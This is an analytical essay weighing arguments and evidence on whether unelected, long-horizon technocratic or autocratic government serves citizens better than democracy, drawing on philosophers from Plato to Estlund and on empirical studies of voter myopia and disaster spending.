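# Does Technocratic, Long-Horizon Government Serve Citizens Better Than Democracy?

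## The question and the kinds of government compared

Political philosophers have argued since ancient Greece over whether ordinary citizens should choose and dismiss their rulers, and in recent decades economists and political scientists have used statistics to study the question. One of the main arguments against elections is that they discourage long-term investment. Many valuable public investments cost money for years before they bring benefits, and voters may punish a government for the cost. Critics of democracy infer that a government voters cannot punish would serve them better. Defenders of democracy answer that such a government would have less reason to care about citizens, and that nobody could stop it when it made a mistake.

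Suppose a railway takes ten years to build, with taxpayers paying every year and nobody able to ride it until the eleventh. If elections come every four years, the cabinet that approves the line faces voters twice before the first train runs, with only torn-up streets and a larger debt to show them, and a later cabinet opens the stations. A ruler who faces no election can wait. But suppose also that in the sixth year the engineers find that a tunnel will cost three times the estimate and a new motorway has taken half the expected passengers, so the work should stop. In a democracy, an opposition party can campaign to cancel the line and newspapers can print the figures. Without elections, cancellation depends on whether the engineers dare to report what they found and whether the ruler has any reason to listen. Elections don't guarantee the right decision, though, because an opposition can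 just as easily campaign against a good railway in its sixth year, and voters looking at a half-dug tunnel may not be able to tell whether the line is worth finishing.

### The terms of the comparison

This report defines democracy narrowly, as a system in which citizens can remove the government in free, contested and regular elections, and autocracy as a system in which they cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines the word more broadly, as a method of collective decision-making in which the participants are equals at some essential stage, so a family or a firm could qualify. The narrow definition is more useful here because it isolates citizens' power to dismiss the government, which is what the railway's builders have to worry about.

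Insulation is the degree to which a decision-maker keeps office regardless of what voters think of the decision. A time horizon is how far ahead the decision-maker gives weight to the effects of a choice. Insulation does not always produce a long horizon, though much of the case for unelected government assumes it does. A general who seized power last month and expects a rival to try the same next spring is completely insulated from voters but has a horizon of less than a year.

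Technocracy is rule by technocrats, whom the political scientist Robert Putnam defines as persons "who exercise power by virtue of their technical knowledge" (quoted in Liu Yongmou, *The Benefits of Technocracy in China*, Issues in Science and Technology). This definition does not mention elections. Whether rulers are experts is separate from whether citizens can dismiss them, so there are four possible combinations.

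| | Citizens can remove the government by election (democracy) | Citizens cannot remove the government by election (autocracy) |
|---|---|---|
| **Power rests on technical knowledge** | An independent central bank | Singapore's government under Lee Kuan Yew |
| **Power rests on something else** | An ordinary elected cabinet | A kleptocracy |

The central bank belongs in the left-hand column because an elected legislature wrote its governors' mandate and can rewrite it, although the governors never stand for election. Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, calls unelected bodies that answer to elected ones "border cases", which only some theorists class as democratic.

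Whole cabinets can belong to the same category. *Technocratic Governments in Europe* (Pastorella, 2016) examines the purest type, a cabinet of non-partisan experts under a non-partisan prime minister, with enough time and a broad enough mandate to change the status quo. Such a cabinet needs parliament's confidence to govern and falls when parliament withdraws it, which is Pastorella's reply to commentators who called the technocratic governments of Greece and Italy in 2011 a suspension of democracy. Voters also seem to punish the parties that support such a cabinet, though nobody had gathered systematic evidence on that.

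The table classes Singapore as an autocracy even though Lee, prime minister from 1959 to 1990, held regular elections, because those elections were not free. According to *Lee Kuan Yew's Enigma*, a commentary from the Washington think-tank CSIS, Lee and his associates jailed opponents or ruined them through civil suits for slander, and bankruptcy then barred the losers from running for office. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) also counts Singapore among the autocracies that grew fast. The same column includes kleptocracies, where rulers use office mainly to enrich themselves, but these have almost nothing else in common with Lee's Singapore.

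Governments fit the table's categories to varying degrees. The writer Dan Wang calls China an "engineering state", and Liu wrote in 2016 that more than half of its ministries had heads with engineering degrees or engineering experience. But Liu adds that loyalty to the party and good relations with its leaders remain critical for promotion, and that it is far from clear how much these officials use their technical knowledge once they reach the top.

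### Epistocracy and political meritocracy

Two other proposals for giving knowledge more power are often called technocracy. The first is epistocracy, the philosopher David Estlund's word for a system that formally allocates political power by knowledge or competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* lists several forms: extra votes for university graduates, as John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861; an exam that citizens must pass to vote; votes weighted by political knowledge; and expert panels that can veto legislation. Mulligan's *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* proposes combining the widest possible suffrage with votes weighted by competence.

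A technocracy puts experts in office, whereas most epistocratic schemes give better-informed people more say in elections. Those voters can still elect non-experts, and the government they elect has to face them again in four years. Weighted voting therefore does little to insulate a government from electoral pressure. To argue that it would lead to more long-term investment, such as railways, its advocates would also have to show that informed voters are patient.

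The philosopher Jason Brennan's proposed epistocratic council differs in this respect. Its members would qualify by passing a competency exam and could veto legislation. All citizens might vote on what the exam should cover, but Vandamme observes that members would be largely unconstrained by public opinion during their term. Brennan (2016) grants that people would abuse any epistocratic system, and expects it to work better in New Zealand or Denmark than in Russia or Venezuela, where whoever designed the voting requirements would be more likely to rig them. He rightly adds that the same is true of democracy, but an electorate that still includes everyone has at least some chance of voting the riggers out.

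Political meritocracy is the political theorist Daniel A. Bell's term for choosing leaders "in accordance with ability and virtue", as quoted from his book *The China Model* (2015) in The New Rambler's *Meritocracy with Chinese Characteristics*. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The China Model* explains that Bell distinguishes this way of choosing a country's top leaders from the practice in liberal democracies of appointing neutral experts to narrow domains. In *Introduction to The China Model*, Bell (2018) defends an arrangement for China in which localities hold elections, intermediate levels of government experiment with policies, and exams and past performance decide who governs the country. He does not pursue the option of giving educated people extra votes, which he considers politically unrealistic.

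Bell argues that when the needs of voters conflict seriously with those of people who have no vote, such as future generations, the voters almost always win. This flaw in electoral democracy bears directly on the railway. His practical example of a remedy is Singapore's president, who can veto policies that would harm future generations. Bell's overall claim is more modest than the book's reputation suggests. He does not try to show that meritocracy consistently produces better results than elections, only that a one-party system which is unlikely to collapse has some good in it and could improve. His theory selects officials for both ability and virtue, so he made a large concession in a later reply to critics (Bell, 2017). He acknowledged that China's system had perhaps done well at promoting able officials but had clearly not done well at promoting virtuous ones, since so many had used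 public resources for private gain.

### Two comparisons that share a name

"Experts against voters" can mean a comparison within one country or between countries. Within a democracy, the question is whether an unelected body, such as a central bank, a court or a planning agency, decides better than elected politicians would. Between countries, the question is whether autocracies govern better than democracies. People often confuse the two questions and use evidence about one to answer the other without showing that it applies.

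Elected legislators choose a central bank's goal. Its powers cover one field, independent newspapers criticise it, and parliament can change its charter. If a planning agency built a railway on the same terms, many of the checks that could stop a bad tunnel would remain. An autocrat who builds the railway also chooses the goal, controls or frightens the newspapers, and answers to no later parliament. So even if a country does well to take interest rates away from ministers, that is no reason to stop electing ministers. Likewise, the ruin that some dictators have caused is no argument against independent central banks. Liu points out in Issues in Science and Technology that every modern society grants power to technical knowledge in particular sectors, such as medicine and civil engineering. Vandamme argues that how we judge epistocracy should affect how we view the gradual shift of power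 to central banks, courts and the European Commission. It can do so only up to a point, because those bodies work inside systems whose voters can still change the government.

### The argument for insulated rule

The case for long-horizon unelected government is stronger when its steps stand apart, because each then has to earn its own support.

1. **Long-term bets benefit citizens.** Some policies that cost money now and bring uncertain gains years later, like the railway, leave citizens better off than they would otherwise be.
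2. **Elections deter them.** Governments that must soon face voters avoid such policies, or abandon them halfway, because the costs arrive before the gains.
3. **Insulated rulers look further ahead.** Rulers whom voters cannot remove give more weight to effects that lie ten or twenty years off.
4. **They will use that freedom for citizens.** Such rulers will choose the policies that are good for the population, and not the ones that are good for themselves, their families or their party.
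5. **Their mistakes will not cost more than their boldness gains.** Rulers who can act without consent will sometimes be wrong on a large scale, and the losses from those errors will be smaller than the benefits of the projects that elected governments would have refused.

If all five premises hold, citizens do better under insulated rule. But the premises depend on one another, and whether the others benefit citizens depends on the fourth. Millemaci and colleagues distinguish having a long horizon (premise 3) from putting citizens' welfare first (premise 4). An autocrat may do the first without the second, while a democratic government may pursue welfare only as far as the next election. A kleptocrat who expects to rule for thirty years satisfies premise 3 but not premise 4. They quote the economist Robert Barro, who wrote in 1996 that dictators come in two types, one whose aims often conflict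 with growth and one whose interests favour it, and that the "theory that determines which kind of dictatorship will prevail is missing".

Defenders have offered two kinds of reason for premise 4. Plato and Bell would educate or examine candidates so that only the wise and public-spirited reach the top. Others appeal to self-interest, reasoning that a ruler with a secure stake in the economy gains when it grows. The second reason depends less on the ruler's character, but it supports only policies from which the ruler also profits, so it would justify a railway to the ruler's port more easily than a clinic in a poor district.

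### From the ship of state to the Lee thesis

Plato gives the oldest famous version of the argument in Book 6 of the *Republic* (in *The Complete Plato*). He describes a ship whose captain is taller and stronger than the crew but a little deaf, short-sighted and not much of a navigator. The sailors quarrel over who has the right to steer, though none has learned to navigate. They admire whoever can help them control the captain by force or fraud. In the translation reproduced in Antigone's *Navigating the Modern World* (2022), the true navigator has to study the seasons, the sky, the stars and the winds, so the crew thinks him a useless stargazer.

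The image makes a good case that steering takes skill, but it also assumes that everyone aboard wants to reach the same port and that the navigator means to take them there. Plato saw that skill was not enough and asked for philosopher-kings with moral character as well as wisdom, in effect making premise 4 a requirement for ruling. Thomas Hobbes later criticized democracy on other grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought monarchy better because no single person in a democracy makes much difference to the outcome, so nobody feels responsible for it. Mill wanted extra votes for the educated, but he also held that giving everyone a share of power forces rulers to consider the interests of more people.

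Lee Kuan Yew restated the case for poor countries in the twentieth century. In *Democracy and Human Rights for the World*, Lee (1992) said in Tokyo that a country must first develop economically, after which democracy may follow, and that with few exceptions democracy had not brought good government to new developing countries. By good government Lee meant honest and effective rule that keeps order under law and looks after people's food, housing, work, health and schooling. To get it, Lee recommended the property and educational qualifications for voters that Britain and the United States had once used, with village headmen or chiefs as the basis of rural representation. The educational qualification is a form of epistocracy.

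In that speech, Lee argued mainly from stability and discipline. Economists have since given more prominence to the claim about time horizons. Millemaci and colleagues use the economist Amartya Sen's term for the view, the "Lee thesis", and describe a large part of it as the idea that electoral pressure deters governments from policies with high short-run costs.

Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, had earlier called it the "Lee hypothesis" and raised two objections. First, the evidence was selective, since anyone who cites Singapore or South Korea must also explain Botswana, a democracy and the fastest-growing country in Africa. Second, the policies behind East Asia's growth (schooling, land reform, openness to trade, and incentives for investment and export) were by then well understood, and nothing indicated that any of them needed an authoritarian government.

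The second objection is more fundamental, but it overlooks that a policy can be consistent with democracy and still lose every vote on it. Lee's example in Tokyo was land reform, which elected legislatures in the Philippines and Pakistan had blocked because landlords held most of the seats and controlled their peasants' votes. In assessing premise 2, it is fair to ask whether this counts against elections in general or only against elections that landlords control.

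### What evidence can settle

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. Researchers can study whether governments cut investment before elections, how long unelected rulers expect to stay in power, and what they do with that time. The other three premises mix fact with judgement. Passenger numbers and construction costs help show whether the railway was a good investment, but they don't determine how much weight to give a traveller thirty years from now against a taxpayer today. Historians can establish what a ruler did with power, but saying that the ruler used it "for citizens" requires a view of what is good for them. Assessing premise 5 means weighing gains against losses, which requires a moral judgement whenever many people gain and a few lose, perhaps even their lives.

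The list also omits a moral premise, that a system of government is good only so far as its results are good. Lee held a similar view. TribLive quotes him as saying that the "ultimate test" of a political system is whether it helps a society improve "the standard of living for the majority of its people". Bell thinks results are the relevant test for China because surveys find that East Asian citizens value democracy more for its consequences than for its procedures. These surveys suggest that arguments from results may persuade people there, but they don't show that only results should count. Someone who thinks a say in government is valuable in itself can accept all five premises and still want the election.

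## What counts as citizens' welfare, and whether results are all that matters

All five premises refer to what is good for citizens, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Philosophers use "welfare" and "well-being" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Sen's capability approach is another way to compare lives.

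### What makes a life go well

A hedonist holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by their intensity and duration. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things as well as feel that they have done them. The objection also applies to politics. A government that controls the news might keep citizens content by hiding the collapse of a railway tunnel, and a hedonist would have to count that contentment in full for as long as it lasted.

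Economists turned to desire theories of welfare partly because pleasure is hard to measure. On these theories, people are better off when they get more of what they want. Since choices reveal wants, economists can rank outcomes and attach money values to them. But people may want things only because they know no alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan, brought up to be a monk, who could leave to become a cook or gardener but stays because he has no conception of either life. Citizens who have known only one kind of government may prefer it for the same reason. Some desire theorists therefore ask what people would want if they knew all the facts. Even a fully informed and brilliant mathematician, though, might want above all to count blades of grass, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be the best life for her.

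Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics call this view elitist. Defenders can answer that autonomy may be on the list, and that knowing what is good for people does not entitle anyone to force it on them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) defines capabilities as what people can do or be if they choose, such as being educated, well nourished or able to travel, and calls the ones they have realised "functionings". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives two of Sen's reasons for measuring welfare by capabilities instead of income or satisfaction. People differ in what they can do with the same resources, so someone who uses a wheelchair may need more money than a neighbour to get around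 the same city. People also adapt to hardship, and the very sick may sincerely report good health because they never expected better. *The Capability Approach* describes the approach as a flexible framework more than a precise theory, so its supporters can still disagree about which capabilities matter most.

### How the choice of measure reverses a ranking

Suppose that either of two governments could rule the same country, with these invented results.

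| | Government A (autocracy) | Government B (democracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Life expectancy | 78 years | 80 years |
| Political freedom (0 to 10) | 2 | 9 |

Anyone who measures satisfied preferences by what people can afford will choose A. A hedonist also needs to know how pleasant people find their lives. If citizens rate an average year at 6 out of 10 under both governments, B scores higher, with 480 points per lifetime against 468. If the higher income under A raises the average rating there to 6.2, A's total rises to 484 and exceeds B's.

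For an objective-list theorist or a user of the capability approach, the ranking depends on what the list includes. Convert each result to a score between 0 and 1, with income running from 0 to 40,000 and life expectancy from 50 to 90. A then scores 0.75 for income, 0.70 for life expectancy and 0.20 for freedom, while B scores 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. On income and life expectancy alone, A wins by 0.725 to 0.625. With all three weighted equally, B wins by 0.72 to 0.55. If *w* is the weight on political freedom, and the other two share the rest equally, the totals are:

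- A = 0.725(1 − *w*) + 0.20*w*
- B = 0.625(1 − *w*) + 0.90*w*

The totals are equal when *w* is 0.125, so anyone who gives political freedom more than an eighth of the weight prefers B. The ranking also depends on the scales. If the life expectancy scale runs from 75 to 80 instead, B scores 0.75 and A scores 0.675 even when freedom has no weight.

Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, would count political freedom as part of welfare, because he considers exclusion from political life "a major deprivation" in itself. If he is right, a study that compares governments only on growth and health omits part of welfare. A hedonist would reply that exclusion itself does not harm a citizen who has no interest in politics and does not mind being unable to vote.

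### Whose welfare counts

Averages can hide how a government treats particular people. In a country of 100 people, one government might give 90 people a welfare level of 10 and the rest a level of 1, while another might give everyone 8. A utilitarian would choose the first because it produces more total welfare, 910 against 800. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would choose the second. John Rawls's difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, supports the same choice.

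A democracy can treat its citizens unequally. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, the philosopher Richard Arneson (2019) asks readers to picture Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where a stable Protestant majority could pass laws that subordinated Catholics even though every Catholic had a vote. But votes can protect a minority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. A minority's votes probably protect it most where no party can be sure of winning without them.

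People not yet born have no vote under any system, yet the case for long-term bets depends heavily on them. Arneson gives the example of climate change. Cutting emissions costs present voters money and mostly benefits future generations and strangers in poor countries, and he doubts that voters will willingly pay. He also notes the philosopher John Broome's reply that unchecked emissions would harm future people so much that the present generation could cut emissions, pass on other costs in return, and still leave nobody worse off. Governments do something similar when they borrow to build a railway and leave later passengers to repay the debt. So helping future people does not always require voters to sacrifice, although someone still has to persuade them to accept the arrangement.

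### Steady and volatile governments

Nobody who chooses a form of government knows how well it will govern, so attitudes to risk also affect the ranking. Suppose a steady government will certainly produce an average income of 20,000, while a volatile one is equally likely to produce 36,000 or 4,000. The volatile government's expected income is also 20,000, so a risk-neutral evaluator, who considers only expected income, ranks the two equally.

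A risk-averse evaluator thinks that an extra thousand matters more to the poor than to the rich. A simple way to express this is to value an income, in thousands, by its square root. The steady government's income of 20,000 is then worth √20, or about 4.5, while the volatile government's equally likely incomes of 36,000 and 4,000 are worth the average of √36 and √4, which is 4. Since 4 is the square root of 16, this evaluator would prefer any steady income above 16,000 to the gamble, and so would give up to 4,000, a fifth of average income, to avoid the risk.

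The comparison changes if the two governments have the same mean growth rate instead of the same mean income. Starting from 10,000, steady growth of 3 per cent a year gives about 18,100 after twenty years. A government equally likely to deliver 5 per cent or 1 per cent a year for the whole period gives about 26,500 or 12,200, with a mean of roughly 19,400. The risk-neutral evaluator now prefers the volatile government because, with compounding, growing two points faster than 3 per cent adds more income than growing two points slower takes away. A sufficiently risk-averse evaluator still prefers the steady one. This matters for the case against democracy because growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies.

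Some people also bear more of the risk than others. Sen points out that a 10 per cent fall in national income may look small after decades of growth at 5 or 10 per cent a year, but it can ruin lives if the losses fall on the unemployed and others least able to bear them. Someone who gives priority to the worst off will therefore often make the same choice as someone who is averse to risk.

### The case for judging by results

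The argument rests on an unstated premise that only results count, a view philosophers call instrumentalism. Instrumentalists judge those results by impartial moral standards. One argument for this view starts from the fact that political power is power over other people. If only those people's interests or rights can justify such power, then only results can justify how it is distributed.

Arneson supports instrumentalism with a story about five strangers in danger on a mountain, who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers, and the two novices demand an equal vote because the decisions affect everyone equally. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers, arguing that nobody has a moral right to a share in decisions if that share makes the decisions worse and so causes others serious, avoidable harm. To answer the objection that this is an emergency, he imagines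 a mountain so tall that the descent takes a lifetime, and he still sees no right to an equal say.

In another of Arneson's examples, refugees are drowning off a beach and only a few sunbathers, trained as lifeguards, can organise a rescue. The others have a duty to help, and they can do so effectively only by following the lifeguards' orders, so they have a duty to obey. Arneson extends this to states. If only an undemocratic government could prevent anarchy, people would have a duty to cooperate with it, though he calls that a "big if".

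Arneson supports democracy because he expects it to produce better results, and he denies that experts have any right to rule either. Experts might pass better laws and still leave people with worse lives, if voting makes citizens more public-spirited and cooperative.

The mountain, like Plato's ship, is an easier case than politics because everyone wants to reach the same place. In politics, people who are good at achieving goals can be just as good at achieving bad ones. The climbers' past climbs also show who can guide them, whereas Arneson admits that nobody knows how to design a neutral test for the ability to recognise justice.

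Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) adds a pessimistic view of voters to the instrumentalist case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Brennan among theorists who draw on evidence that citizens know little about politics and often reason to protect their political identities. Mill thought that taking part in politics improves people, but Brennan argues that it harms their characters and relationships. He also observes that an undemocratic government could in principle be liberal, although democracies have a much better record of protecting civil freedoms.

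The demographic objection seems the most serious one to epistocracy, Brennan's alternative to democracy. A test of knowledge may select people who share some other trait that biases their judgement. David Estlund raised this point in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on the online forum Cato Unbound. Caplan's research had controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund replied that educated people might share some further bias that nobody has yet learned to look for. He claimed only that citizens could reasonably suspect such a bias, not that it exists, but reasonable suspicion matters for his theory of authority.

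### Why knowing best may not be enough

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. He denies that knowing better gives them authority, which he defines as the moral power to require others to act. He calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy and answers it with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than a patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government.

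Estlund argues that even if Catholics are right about what the law should be, it does not follow that they may rule everyone else, and he thinks the same is true of economists. In his view, a justification for rule must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. These include many mistaken views but exclude crazy and vicious ones, so a Nazi's objection does not count. Estlund conjectures that no claim to superior political wisdom would pass this test.

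Estlund does not think fairness is enough either. If a fair procedure were all that mattered, a state could replace elections with coin flips, which are cheaper and treat everyone equally because no one can influence the outcome. He infers that democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would. He compares it to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a convict whom he privately believes innocent, because a proper trial has some moral force even when the verdict is wrong. It has that force partly because trials tend to find the truth. In the same way, a citizen may have to pay a somewhat unjust tax that a properly working democracy has passed.

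Caplan objected that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that some bosses are legitimate and denied only that knowing best makes someone a legitimate boss. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" still seems a better reason for bossing people than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy.

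Caplan has a point, because much depends on who decides which views are disqualified, and a reasonable citizen who thinks most voters are ignorant could reject majority rule. Estlund's best reply is that citizens have to accept less under equal voting than under rule by experts, because equal voting doesn't rank anyone's judgement above anyone else's. This is a good argument against giving experts power just because of their expertise. It is weaker when the difference in results is enormous, because a citizen may reasonably care more about surviving a famine than about who claims to know best.

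### An equal say

Other philosophers defend democracy as something people owe one another as equals. Thomas Christiano argues that society should advance everyone's interests equally, but that people are biased and often wrong about their own and others' interests. He also argues that each person has a fundamental interest in being able to see that others treat them as an equal. When people disagree about how to shape their society, he thinks only an equal say lets them see this. An autocrat who secretly weighed everyone's interests equally would not meet this standard, because citizens could not tell that he was doing so.

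Persistent minorities are the hardest problem for this view. A group that loses every vote may see little sign that it is treated as equal. Christiano replies that public equality also forbids majorities to abolish anyone's democratic rights or basic liberties. That would rule out the worst treatment of a minority, but the group could still lose every vote on schools, roads and taxes.

Niko Kolodny starts from social status. He argues that political decisions direct the use of force, and that the power to use force usually determines who holds other powers, so people with more control over that force are to that extent superior to others. Arneson replies that democratic Northern Ireland was rigidly hierarchical, while an unelected leader could in principle keep everyone else on equal terms. Another difficulty is that Kolodny's ideal requires equal influence but not any particular amount of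 it, so a lottery that gave nobody any influence would satisfy it. Kolodny is open to letting results decide among systems that give nobody more power than anyone else.

In a related argument, Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, so the subjects of a kind autocrat are still unfree. Arneson answers that a state which never abused its power might be the only thing able to stop private citizens from bullying one another. Pettit could grant this and still ask what would keep such a state from abusing its power, since its subjects could not vote it out.

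### Sen's three values of democracy

Sen thinks democracy has intrinsic value because taking part in political life is part of living well. He also thinks it has instrumental value because votes and criticism make governments pay attention to people's needs, as in his argument about famine. Finally, he thinks it has constructive value because public discussion helps people learn from one another and work out what they need and value.

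The constructive value of democracy challenges every measure of welfare based on preferences. If debate helps form what people want, an autocrat cannot learn what they would want after debate by silencing it and granting whatever they still ask for. Sen's example is the Indian state of Kerala, where the fertility rate had fallen to 1.7, below China's 1.9, without coercion. He credits public discussion of how high fertility affected young women, and says high female literacy helped.

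Literacy may account for much of that fall. Sen also defines democracy broadly, to include free discussion and uncensored news as well as elections. A government could allow open debate without letting citizens vote it out, and so keep part of democracy's constructive value. But few rulers who fear removal would risk open debate, so in practice free debate and free elections tend to go together.

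### Performance legitimacy

Outside philosophy, people who judge governments by results often appeal to performance legitimacy, the idea that a government earns acceptance or even the right to rule by delivering prosperity, security and public works. Kaiser Kuo, who hosts a podcast on China, makes this case in *The Great Reckoning* (The Ideas Letter, 2025). He writes that China has lifted nearly 800 million people out of extreme poverty since the early 1980s, about three-quarters of the worldwide reduction. Life expectancy rose from 33 in 1960 to 78 in 2023, almost the same as in the United States, and income per person rose from a few hundred dollars in the late 1970s to over $13,000.

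Kuo argues that legitimacy now rests increasingly, though not exclusively, on such performance, but he does not declare authoritarian systems superior. He sets aside China's restrictions on political pluralism, its use of preemptive detention and its pressure on religious and ethnic expression, because he thinks Western readers bring these up to avoid facing the achievements. That may be a good way to unsettle complacent readers, but a full account of welfare has to include the people in detention. The life-expectancy figures also start in 1960, when China was in the middle of a famine that, by Sen's account, killed nearly 30 million people while the government left its faulty policies uncorrected. Part of the later rise was therefore recovery from a disaster that happened under the same ruling party.

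Citizens' acceptance of a government is also different from its right to rule. Citizens may accept a government because it has made them richer. Estlund uses "legitimacy" to mean the moral permission to enforce commands, and holds that this permission depends on how the government reached its decisions. Kuo's figures could help explain why many Chinese citizens accept their government, but they cannot show whether it is morally permitted to jail those who don't.

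Messingschlager (2025), in *Scale Is Not a System*, replies to Kuo mostly by arguing about results. He agrees that electricity, transport and clean energy have greatly improved people's lives. But he argues that legitimacy based on performance rises and falls with growth, and weakens when debts mount or people expect more than the government can deliver. Officials whose standing depends on output have reason to exaggerate their statistics, hide liabilities and overbuild. Solar capacity, for example, does little for the climate until grid operators can store the power or send it where people need it.

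Messingschlager concludes that good performance cannot last without accurate measurement, open criticism and courts that can force disclosure. He grants that China has adapted well in several fields, so his claim is about what is likely over decades. Elected governments also embellish their statistics, but their opponents gain by exposing this. His argument is persuasive but limited, because it defends procedures only for the results they produce. If an autocracy found another way to catch its mistakes, Messingschlager's main objection would be much weaker, but Christiano's and Kolodny's would remain.

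### What approval surveys can show

High approval ratings, which defenders of autocracies often cite as evidence that citizens are satisfied, are hard to interpret where people fear punishment for criticism. Suppose that 90 per cent of respondents say they approve of the government. True approval is 80 per cent if half of those who disapprove hide it, and 50 per cent if four-fifths do. As long as nobody pretends to disapprove, the survey shows only that at least 10 per cent of respondents disapprove.

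Researchers can reduce the fear by asking indirectly. In a list experiment, they show a random half of respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three statements plus a fourth, "I support the leader." If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 70 per cent of respondents support the leader, and the interviewer usually cannot tell which individuals do. Ordinary surveys can still be informative about safer subjects, such as bus services, or about changes over time if the level of fear has stayed the same.

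None of these methods can correct for what people have never heard. Respondents may sincerely approve because censors have hidden the government's failures, or because, like the sick people in Sen's example, they have stopped expecting anything better. A hedonist can still count their satisfaction as welfare, but Sen would not treat their approval as a considered judgement, since they have had no chance to hear the government's critics and debate the matter.

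## Whether elections make governments short-sighted

The second premise of the case for insulated rule is that elections deter governments from long-term investments. A cabinet could lose votes over a railway for several reasons, some of which have little to do with how much voters care about the future. People who accept the premise often blame the voters, though, assuming that most would rather have a small benefit this year than a large one in fifteen years.

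Voters may be impatient, valuing a benefit less simply because it comes later. They may be patient but unable to see what they are getting, as when a levee prevents a flood. They may want a railway but expect the next government to spend the money on something else. Or most voters may favour the railway, but an organised group that would bear the early costs, such as landowners along the route, may have enough influence in parliament to block it.

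Impatient voters and distrustful voters can vote the same way. Suppose a project promises a voter 1,000 in forty years. An impatient voter who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, and is certain the money will arrive, values the promise at 1,000/1.03⁴⁰, or about 307. A second voter doesn't discount the future at all but thinks that each of the next ten governments has a one-in-ten chance of diverting the money. She values the promise at 1,000 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 349. Both would vote against paying 400 for it now. A law that put the money beyond ministers' reach would change only the second voter's mind.

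| Obstacle | Evidence that would point to it | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | Support falls with delay even among people who are sure of the benefit | Borrowing, so that later beneficiaries pay |
| Invisible results | Voters reward an investment once somebody tells them about it | Publicity and independent audits |
| Distrust of later governments | Support falls with delay mainly among people who distrust government | Earmarked funds and cross-party agreements |
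| Organised opposition | Parliament rejects policies that win majorities in polls and referendums | Compensation, or a bargain with the group |

The distinction matters because a government may have to override impatient voters, but it can tackle the other obstacles and still hold elections.

### Disaster relief and disaster prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), a well-known study of voter myopia, compared US county election returns with federal disaster spending for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. Its regressions compared each county with itself over time and removed effects common to the whole country in a given election. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points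 of the vote in a county, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles cost about $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage in the next cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar. When they included later years, assuming 4 per cent interest and works that lose 6 per cent of their effectiveness annually, they valued each dollar at about $15. These figures are averages, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the best unfunded project would return somewhat less. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief. An official who knows that a levee is the better investment still has a reason to spend the money on relief after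 a flood, and doing so would be pandering.

Despite the title, the study gives little support to the idea that voters are impatient. Impatient voters should have responded more to spending in the last year before an election than to spending over three years, but the effects were about the same size. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term. They rewarded only money paid directly to individuals, and not collective relief such as clearing debris, even though both came equally soon after the disaster. This looks more like a preference for private payments over public goods than a dislike of waiting. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, who have studied voters' patience directly, point out that the timing test compared periods only two years apart, perhaps too short a difference for impatience to show.

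Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that votes reveal what voters prefer. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69 per cent would put disaster prevention ahead of relief, while 20 per cent would put relief first. A second survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds, gave similar results. The researchers also asked respondents to judge imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

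People give up nothing by approving of an imaginary governor, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Since 1990, state legislatures had put eleven referendums on disaster preparedness on general-election ballots. Voters passed nine of them (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of legislature-initiated referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, and legislatures tend to call votes they expect to win, sometimes just after a disaster. But the results would be hard to explain if voters were indifferent to prevention.

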